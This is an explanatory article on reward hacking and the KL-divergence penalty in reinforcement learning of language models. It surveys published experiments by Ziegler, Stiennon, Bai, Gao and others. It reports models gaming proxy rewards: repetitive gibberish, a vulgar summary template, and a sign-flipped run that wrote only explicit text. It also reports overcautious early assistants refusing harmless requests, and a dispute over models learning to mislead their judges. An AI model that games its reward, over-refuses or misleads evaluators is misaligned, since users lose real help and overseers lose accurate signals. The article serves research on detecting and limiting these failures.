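# Reward hacking and KL divergence in online reinforcement learning of language models

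## Training a language model on a reward, and what KL divergence measures

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, some procedure gives each output a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to imitate human text, because a reward can capture distinctions that imitation misses. For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the usual imitation objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a slightly different synonym. But a reward only approximates the quality that developers want, and a model trained against it for long enough can score higher and higher while its text gets worse. This is called reward hacking. The best-known safeguard penalizes the model for moving away from its starting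 point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that expresses how far one probability distribution departs from another.

### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. A model that generates text this way is called autoregressive.

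Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. The environment adds no randomness, because the next state is always the current text plus the chosen token.

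The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. If the policy gives the first token probability 0.8 and the second 0.6, the two-token reply has probability 0.48. Over hundreds of tokens, this product becomes extremely small, so practitioners add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. This is why many formulas in this field contain sums of log-probabilities.

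### A reward learned from comparisons

Some rewards are easy to compute: a program can check whether the answer to a sum is right. No program can check whether a summary is good, so developers train a second model to predict what people would think of it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, having found in early experiments that people could not give consistent absolute marks. Stiennon and colleagues asked for a choice between two. In both projects the reward model was a language model with a new final layer that returns one number for a prompt and a reply. For pairs, training fits the scores r so that

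probability that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict that people prefer each text half the time. A lead of one point predicts that they prefer A 73% of the time, and a lead of three points predicts 95%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers have to choose one. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the starting model's texts had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1.

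Labellers and researchers often disagree about which text is best. In the four-way choices used by Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely, and those labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on choices between two options, where guessing would give 50%. A reward model therefore approximates the judgments of labellers, which themselves approximate what the developers had in mind. Its score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the developers actually want, which no one can compute directly.

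### The online loop

Training is online when the policy generates its own training texts. In each round, the software draws a batch of prompts, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores each finished reply, and a gradient step changes the policy's weights. The score is for the whole reply; Stiennon and colleagues gave no reward for intermediate tokens. The update uses the advantage, which is the score minus a baseline, such as the average score of several replies to the same prompt. If four replies score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1 and the advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2, so the update raises the probability of the tokens in the first reply, lowers it for those in the last, and makes no adjustment for the middle two. The changed policy then writes the next batch of replies. Ziegler and colleagues used two million replies in batches of 512 or 1,024, or roughly two to four thousand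 rounds.

This training loop changes the texts that the reward model scores. The reward model was trained on human comparisons of texts that came largely from the starting policy or models close to it. Each round makes high-scoring text more common, and after enough rounds few of the policy's replies resemble the texts that people compared, so the reward model's scores are extrapolations.

Optimisation systematically moves the policy towards replies that the reward model overrates. If the reward model overrates length, for example, long replies get positive advantages whether or not they are better, and the update makes them more likely along with the replies that deserve a high reward. Ziegler and colleagues describe the problem as a distributional shift. In some runs, they countered it by collecting fresh comparisons on the current policy's texts and retraining the reward model 19 times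 during training. This requires a steady supply of human labour, whereas a penalty on drift, which they also used, requires only some computation.

### KL to the reference

Measuring drift requires a fixed point. The reference policy supplies it: a frozen copy, usually of the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Since both models can assign a probability to any text, one can take a reply that the policy has written, compute the log-probability of each token under both, subtract, and add up the differences. The average of this sum over the policy's own replies is the KL to the reference:

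KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E [ Σ_t ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, x the prompt, y_t the token at position t, and y_<t the tokens before it. E is the average over prompts and over replies drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a reply with a log-ratio of one nat is about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

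For example, a reply might consist of two tokens, "Yes" and "!". The reference gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The log-ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10, which sum to 1.57 nats. The true average also includes the other possible replies. If the only alternatives are "No" for the first token and a full stop for the second, there are four possible replies. For simplicity, we assume that the second token's probabilities do not depend on the first.

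| Reply | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Log-ratio in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes! | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Yes. | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.22 |
| No! | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| No. | 0.40 | 0.08 | −1.61 |

Two of the four log-ratios are negative, because the policy has made those replies less probable than they were. A single sample can therefore come out below zero, although the true average cannot. Weighting each log-ratio by the policy's probability gives an average of 0.57 nats, which would be zero only if the two columns of probabilities were identical. Using only the sample "Yes!" would overstate the drift almost threefold. Training software has only samples, so how it estimates the average from them matters a good deal.

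KL is a sum over tokens, so it grows with length. A 500-token reply that drifts by 0.02 nats per token drifts by 10 nats in total. Some training logs show KL per token and others show it per text, so comparing two runs requires knowing which figure each log uses.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. Because the average runs over the policy's texts, text that is very improbable under the reference raises KL sharply, while text that the policy has stopped producing hardly affects it. Swapping the models changes the value for the first token of the example from 0.19 to 0.22 nats. For this reason KL is not a true distance, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it one.

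KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether the responses have improved, so an improvement and an exploit can have the same KL divergence in nats. The table would look the same whether "Yes!" were the correct answer, now given with more confidence, or empty flattery that the reward model scores highly.

### The penalised objective

The standard objective puts reward and drift on one scale:

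maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence. The scale of the reward model is a matter of choice, so a value of β can only be interpreted relative to that scale. During training, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward of each reply. With a β of 0.1, the reply "Yes!" receives a penalty of 0.157, which reduces a score of 1 to 0.843, while "No." has a negative log-ratio and so receives a bonus of 0.161. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to increase its reward. The policy that maximises the objective is the reference reweighted towards high-scoring replies.

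Researchers have given several reasons for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and to preserve some variety in the output. In their experiments on style, they also wanted it to keep the text coherent and on topic, which they had not asked their labellers to judge. Stiennon and colleagues give the first two reasons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes a penalty at each token to mitigate overoptimization, which is training past the point where more proxy reward brings less true reward.

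Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL and used a controller to adjust beta by at most 2% per update, raising it when KL was above the target and lowering it when KL was below. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, practitioners later went back to a small constant beta, and many recipes that train on automatic checks have no KL penalty at all.

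### Sampler, trainer and importance weight

In a real training system, two programs compute the policy's probabilities. The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM, generates the replies because it is fast. The trainer, built on a different framework, recomputes the probabilities of those replies and calculates the gradient. The two programs can give different probabilities for the same reply, so with the reference policy there are three distributions. The KL penalty addresses drift from the reference policy, which is separate from the mismatch between sampler and trainer.

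The disagreement arises even when both programs load the same weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to differences in low-level code, numerical precision and the order in which the programs add numbers (computer arithmetic rounds at every step, so the order affects the result). The disagreement is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny difference can switch a token to another sub-network. It grows further when the sampler keeps using an old copy of the weights while the trainer updates them.

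The gap between the sampler and the trainer matters because the update assumes that replies come from the distribution the trainer is improving. The importance weight corrects for this mismatch. It is the probability of a token or text under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. Suppose the sampler writes "!" and the full stop with probability 0.5 each, and the trainer gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The weights are then 1.2 and 0.8. If "!" earns a reward of 1 and the full stop earns 0, the average reward is 0.5 under the sampler. Weighting the rewards changes the average to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, which is the average reward under the trainer's distribution.

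The weight is the product of two factors, one for each source of disagreement. Suppose the trainer would give "!" a probability of 0.52 if it were loaded with the sampler's older parameters. Then the weight of 1.2 is the product of 0.52/0.5 = 1.04, which is a purely numerical difference, and 0.6/0.52 ≈ 1.15, which is the effect of the updates since. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this factorisation in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) apply it to the logarithm of the weight in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, so the two parts add up exactly to the total for every token.

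The weight of a whole text is the product of its token weights, so a thousand tokens with a weight of 1.01 each would give the text a weight of about 21,000. Real weights fall on both sides of 1, but a few texts can still dominate a batch. The effective sample size measures how much this happens. Zheng and colleagues consider whole-text weights too variable to use in most cases. They show that single-token weights approximate whole-text weights well only while the sampler and trainer stay close. Many systems also cap the weight, often at 2, which adds a small bias but makes updates steadier.

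The two most common algorithms also use a probability ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several update steps on one batch. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing that probability further once the ratio has moved outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction of the update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses the same ratio and range, but its baseline is the average reward of several replies to the same prompt, whereas PPO trains a separate model to predict the baseline. In both, the old probabilities come from the policy as it was at the start of the batch, a few updates earlier. Lambert warns readers of training code not to confuse this policy with the reference policy.

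### Reward hacking and policy collapse

Training can go wrong in two ways, with different causes. In reward hacking, the optimisation works as designed but the reward is flawed, so the proxy reward rises while the true reward does not. Lambert's *Lecture 1* lists needless length, telling users what they want to hear, and refusing harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer, among its forms. Policy collapse is a sudden or lasting loss of performance, often with repetitive or incoherent text. The proxy reward usually falls too, because the updates themselves have become faulty.

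Li and colleagues showed that training can collapse even when the reward isn't at fault. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, on arithmetic puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With an up-to-date sampler, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5% in 40 steps. With a sampler that kept its initial weights throughout, and no correction for the mismatch, accuracy fell to 0.2%. The reward was the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from the stale samples.

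The text a model produces is often not enough to distinguish reward hacking from collapse. A reward model far outside its training data can give high scores to gibberish, and Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language among the signs of overoptimization. Training curves are more informative. A proxy reward that rises while independent judgements fall points to hacking. To detect collapse, researchers watch the KL between the sampler and the trainer, which is different from the KL to the reference. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which sudden rises in the sampler-trainer KL contributed to instability and collapse under GRPO.

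The remedies also differ, though with some overlap. Even perfect importance weights do not fix a faulty reward model. A KL penalty does not remove the numerical differences between two programs, but it may reduce their effects. Lambert reports that in a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the final version set beta to zero.

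## Training runs judged by people

Three projects between 2019 and 2022 showed people the output of trained policies and compared their choices with the reward that training had maximised. The models were small by present standards, but because people rather than another model judged the output, these runs are the most direct evidence that text can get worse as the proxy reward rises.

### Training without the penalty

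In one test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone. The reward was the log-odds that the text was positive, according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. Without a KL penalty, the policy gave unrelated excerpts the same continuation: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its texts scored about 8 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

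The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied output. The continuations became less uniform but no more readable, and the mean score was again about 8. Random strings of words are also varied, so the bonus does not favour English over noise, whereas the KL penalty does because it penalises every token that is unlikely under the reference model.

Text from policies trained without the KL penalty was plainly bad, so human judges were more useful for comparing policies that had kept the penalty and wrote coherently. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained on the review classifier with one trained on a reward model learned from 5,000 human comparisons. Three labellers judged the continuations of each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority preferred the second policy's continuation 77% of the time. The penalty had kept the first policy's text readable,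 but it could not correct the mismatch between the classifier's scores and what readers find positive.

### Steering KL towards a target

After each batch, the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to hold KL near a target computes

error = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error).

With a target of 6 nats and a measured KL of 9, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so beta grows by 2%. At 6.6 nats the error is 0.1 and beta grows by 1%. Every KL above 7.2 nats produces the same 2% increase, so beta needs about 35 updates to double, a small part of a run of about two thousand updates. Lambert describes an older variant of PPO that reacted much more abruptly, doubling or halving beta when the KL was too far above or below its target.

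The KL targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens. The researchers had to judge from the generated text whether these targets were right, because the controller could not determine that.

### The sign error

A bug in one training run showed what the reward and the KL penalty each contribute. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which Ziegler and colleagues note would usually have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the run continued to favour natural language. Presumably the first reversal affected the whole training signal, including the penalty, and the second cancelled it for the penalty alone. Because the instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the policy learned to write only such text, however innocent the excerpt it was given. The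 researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run, as workers can stop the line in a Toyota factory.

The reward determines which texts the policy moves towards, and the penalty limits how far it may depart from ordinary language. If the reference can already write the unwanted text fluently, the penalty does little to prevent it. Suppose the reference writes an explicit continuation once in a thousand attempts. A policy that writes only explicit continuations, in the same relative proportions as the reference, has a KL divergence of only log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats from the reference, well within a budget of 10 nats. The faulty run illustrates this problem, but the paper gives no scores or KL values for it.

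### Where readers turned against the summaries

Stiennon and colleagues looked for the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm. They trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using one fixed reward model and varying beta. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation the labellers' preference for them fell below what the reward model predicted. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences.

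Modest changes in beta produced large changes in KL. Three policies with the same starting point and reward model ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats when beta was 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, so halving beta multiplied the KL by five. The paper also includes summaries from a policy at 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary.

At 250 nats, summaries of unrelated posts shared one template. It had a landlord, roommate or job seeker "stubbornly" doing something, followed by a row of question marks, a phrase about "negatively effecting" some part of life, and a vulgar plea for help. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a blog post about the same project, shows how the summary of one post changes as optimisation gets stronger. In that post, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The first summary states his question plainly. The second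 adds "given I live in San Jose CA" to the question of whether it is too late. The third follows the template but still conveys the gist of the post, unlike the GPT-2 gibberish.

Tests of the reward models suggest where parts of the template came from. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the human summary with "What should I do?" added about 66% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time. Both also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. These tests used later reward models than the one behind the template, so the link is plausible but unproven.

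The paper plots the labellers' preferences at each KL but doesn't give the percentages or the number of comparisons for each point, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for an exact turning point in nats. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had a predicted reward near the 99th percentile of the human-written ones. Beyond that level, the reward model gave scores that almost no human summary in the data had received.

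Exact preference rates are available for the two final policies, which were trained against later reward models with a beta of 0.05. At a KL divergence of 18.0 nats, the smaller policy's summaries were preferred to the human ones in 61% of comparisons. The larger policy's summaries, at 14.0 nats, were preferred in about 70%, or 65% after correcting for length. Both policies thus improved clearly even with this much drift.

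The reward model's agreement with labellers fell from 69.7% on pairs of summaries from the larger model before reinforcement learning to 62.3% on pairs from the final policy. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, with a wide margin of error. The improved summaries were probably harder to rank, so falling agreement is not by itself a sign of hacking.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, which draws N summaries from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The KL of this method is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 nats for N = 64. At equal average reward, people found the two methods' summaries about equally good, although the policy trained with PPO had moved further from the starting model. A limit in nats that suits one method may therefore be wrong for another. The researchers also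 tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human summary. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the reward models, so the reversal does not require a learned reward.

### Reward and the square root of KL

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants at Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. They set the KL penalty coefficient, beta, to 0.001. KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 moves a predicted preference from 50% to 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

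Even with so weak a constraint on the policy, the reward for much of training rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. By this rule, a policy that has gained 1 point at 9 nats should have gained 2 points in total at 36 nats.

Bai and colleagues explain the pattern with an argument about small changes. Let s be the size of the change that training has made to the policy. Nobody had tuned the starting policy for this reward, so some direction of change raises the reward immediately, and the gain is about a·s for some constant a. KL starts at zero and cannot be negative, so its curve is flat at the start and then grows with the square of the change, as b·s². Eliminating s gives

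reward gain ≈ (a / √b) · √KL.

If the relation holds, most of the training stays in the range where this approximation works. Bai and colleagues conjecture that the policy is then mostly concentrating on things the starting model could already do, and that a departure from the line might indicate new behaviour. But the formula uses the proxy reward, which can keep rising along the line while the policy exploits the reward model. The line therefore does not show whether readers agree with the score.

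Some runs, especially those with small models, became unstable, and the researchers stopped them early. The instability was a training failure, separate from any exploitation of the reward.

### Two reward models from one set of judgements

Bai and colleagues tested for exploitation without collecting new judgements. They split their existing comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained policies against the first model and used the second only to measure the result. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model scored the policies higher. The difference is a gain that does not carry over to a second sample of similar judgements.

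The researchers repeated the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. When a policy trained against a small reward model, the 52-billion-parameter reward model eventually gave the policy's output low scores.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot detect a mistake both models make. If the crowdworkers favour long replies, both halves of the data contain that preference, and no gap opens between the models' scores however long the replies become. A gap is therefore good evidence of overfitting, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of quality.

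The project also had crowdworkers compare snapshots of its policies and converted their choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The ratings improved considerably during training but did not match the reward model's predictions. This result is milder than the one for summaries, where further training made the text worse.

Overoptimization was visible in the replies of many early policies, which answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the training data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two replies, so the data contained little about what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like, and refusing was an easy way to score well. Training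 on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

New judgements also helped. Bai and colleagues did two runs with about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the original data, while in the other, two-thirds of the comparisons came from improved models, including policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the second run's policy. Since the runs used the same amount of data and the same training settings, the advantage came from judgements on the kind of text that optimisation produces.

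### How far to trust the judges

People can see faults in a policy's output that a reward model misses, but they can also make the same mistakes as the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 human labels, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The labellers liked it slightly less than a baseline that copied the first three sentences.

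Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 and 29 accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But they had wanted summaries in the model's own words. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that they had asked the labellers only to ensure accuracy, and suggests that some labellers checked for copying because it was quick. The reward model had correctly learned the labellers' preference for copying. Reward and human approval rose together, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

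Researchers dispute whether training also makes policies better at deceiving their judges. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, challenges a study that reported such an effect. Two problems in the experimental set-up caused all the reward hacking in the one simulated setting the critics examined. They did not repeat the study's experiments with people, and they still consider the risk plausible.

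Training runs judged by people are also expensive. Stiennon and colleagues hired about 80 contractors, who spent thousands of hours on the training set, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. Researchers therefore get only a few points on a curve, often with one training run per point. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off a graph because they could not estimate the variation between runs. In one of their comparisons, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts, which they attributed to noise.

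*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reran the summarisation set-up with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, but used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of people, so it does not settle whether the old results hold for newer models. The 2020 turning points are a poor guide to present systems in any case, because KL adds up over tokens and a modern reply can be many times longer than a 48-token summary. Automatic judges do make many more measurements practical, enough for researchers to fit curves of gold reward against KL.

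## Experiments in which a second reward model plays the judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fit such curves by replacing the labellers with a large "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward. They could use it to score any policy at any stage of training, and so check directly whether a KL penalty improves the true reward.

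### How the experiment works

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter one from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. A policy generated two replies to each prompt, and the reply with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. The researchers produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy at a time. The gold model scored the results but did not influence this optimisation. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, so any positive gold reward is an improvement.

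They optimised with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, and used a KL penalty in only one of the PPO experiments. Best-of-n sampling, which Stiennon and colleagues had compared with PPO, keeps the highest-scoring of n replies. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which can be derived from the replies' ranks alone. Let u be the share of the policy's replies that score below a given reply. For a random reply, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is n·u^(n−1). The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, log n + (n − 1)·log u, over the chosen replies, for which log u averages −1/n. The formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

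### Two laws for the gold reward

Since the proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of KL, as Bai and colleagues had seen, Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of d = √KL. After trying several forms they settled on

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d).

The coefficients a and b were fitted separately for the two methods. The coefficient a describes how quickly optimisation produces gains at the start, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains.

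The second law has its peak where its derivative is zero. The derivative of a·d is a, and that of b·d·log d is b·log d + b, so the condition is a − b·log d − b = 0, which gives

d = exp(a/b − 1).

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or about 20 nats. It returns to zero when a = b·log d, at d = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats. Under this law, the gain vanishes at e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL of the peak, whatever the coefficients. For best-of-n, the factor is 4. The curve is quite flat near the top, and the gold reward is already 1.5 at 5 nats, so a developer who stops far too early loses much less than one who stops far too late.

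The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose its form when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new scores. The law for reinforcement learning passed a weaker test, in which they fitted its coefficients to the low-KL part of each run and extrapolated to the rest. This second law cannot hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

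Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to distributional shift, as the policy's replies become unlike the reward model's training data. Ordinary noise in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward gained by selection brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far the selection goes. Noise with much heavier tails can break this rule.

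### Effects of size and data

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because b appears in an exponent, even small reductions in b matter. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.8 to 2.2.

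Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold preferences little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the result substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. The researchers found no simple scaling law for the effect of data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a model in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL limit or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A policy limited to a KL divergence of K nats can exceed the average reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the spread of rewards among replies. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the best of these lies only about σ√(2·log 2M) above average. Raising K beyond the logarithm of the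 usable data therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Increasing the data from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the logarithm from 8.0 to 12.6 and the gain by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. They used best-of-n and direct reweighting of the policy's replies, so their KL budgets in nats do not apply to PPO.

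A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor predictor of how well it holds up under optimisation. Gao and colleagues had suspected that proxies with equal test loss would be equally robust to optimisation, and found weak evidence for this. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. They used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine, and compared the gain from optimising against a proxy with the gain from optimising against the gold model. Accuracy correlated with policy performance, at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

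Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared only two policies, and the one with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion but gained less. Both policies' gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds higher gold ratings for both larger policies and larger judges across 16 configurations. It gives no scaling law in KL, because its authors could not fully reconstruct how their KL values had been processed.

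### Why KL cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, and that its gold reward also starts to decline at a much larger KL. Best-of-n selects from the starting policy's replies, so its KL grows only with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

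Some of the KL that reinforcement learning adds is unrelated to the reward. A policy can drift towards different but equally good wording, which raises KL without changing either reward. Conversely, a change that adds very little KL can alter behaviour a lot if it affects the right tokens. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Its higher KL therefore did not show that it overoptimized more.

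Even with one method, models of different sizes can give different results at the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes online training of Pythia models with a bonus for varied output and no reference policy. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models had not collapsed. A KL limit that works for one model is therefore at best a starting point for another.

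### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of beta. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, and beta determined only where the movement ended. A penalised run had no higher gold reward than an unpenalised one at the same KL, so the penalty did not seem to steer the policy towards better replies. The researchers compare the effect to early stopping, which means ending a run before it does harm.

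In the illustrative example, a run whose beta lets it settle at 20 nats ends with a gold reward of 1.8. A run without a penalty also has a gold reward of 1.8 at 20 nats, before the reward falls, so a developer who saved the policy at that point would get the same gold reward as with the penalty. If beta lets the policy settle at 60 nats, the gold reward is 1.4, the same as in the unpenalised run at 60 nats.

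At a given KL, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurable increase in gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was all error. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a simple reason why one might expect this: a policy confined to a smaller region around the reference still maximises the same faulty reward within it. The penalty is still useful for limiting how far the policy moves, however. Outside a simulation, deciding when to stop early takes human judgements. Choosing beta takes similar judgements, but once beta is set, the penalty keeps the policy near the reference without further attention.

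Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, and they mostly used the defaults for PPO. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO's limit on the size of each update slowed the drift from the starting policy. They do not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, however, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was eventually overoptimized even when PPO's permitted range was as narrow as 0.0001 on either side of 1.

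### Later tests of the penalty

A recent experiment of the same kind offers limited support for the early-stopping result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. As in earlier experiments, proxy reward rose while gold reward fell when they trained policies with GRPO against judges that score without reasoning first. They used no KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. That agrees with the 2022 finding, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of gold scores at equal KL.

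An older test shows how much performance is lost when a KL penalty is the only defence against reward hacking. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. If four proxies score a reply 2 and the fifth scores it 0.5, the first method gives the reply 0.5, and the second, with a multiple of 0.5, lowers its mean of 1.7 to about 1.5. Both methods therefore reduce the reward for a reply that exploits a mistake only some of the proxies make. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 7 billion, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

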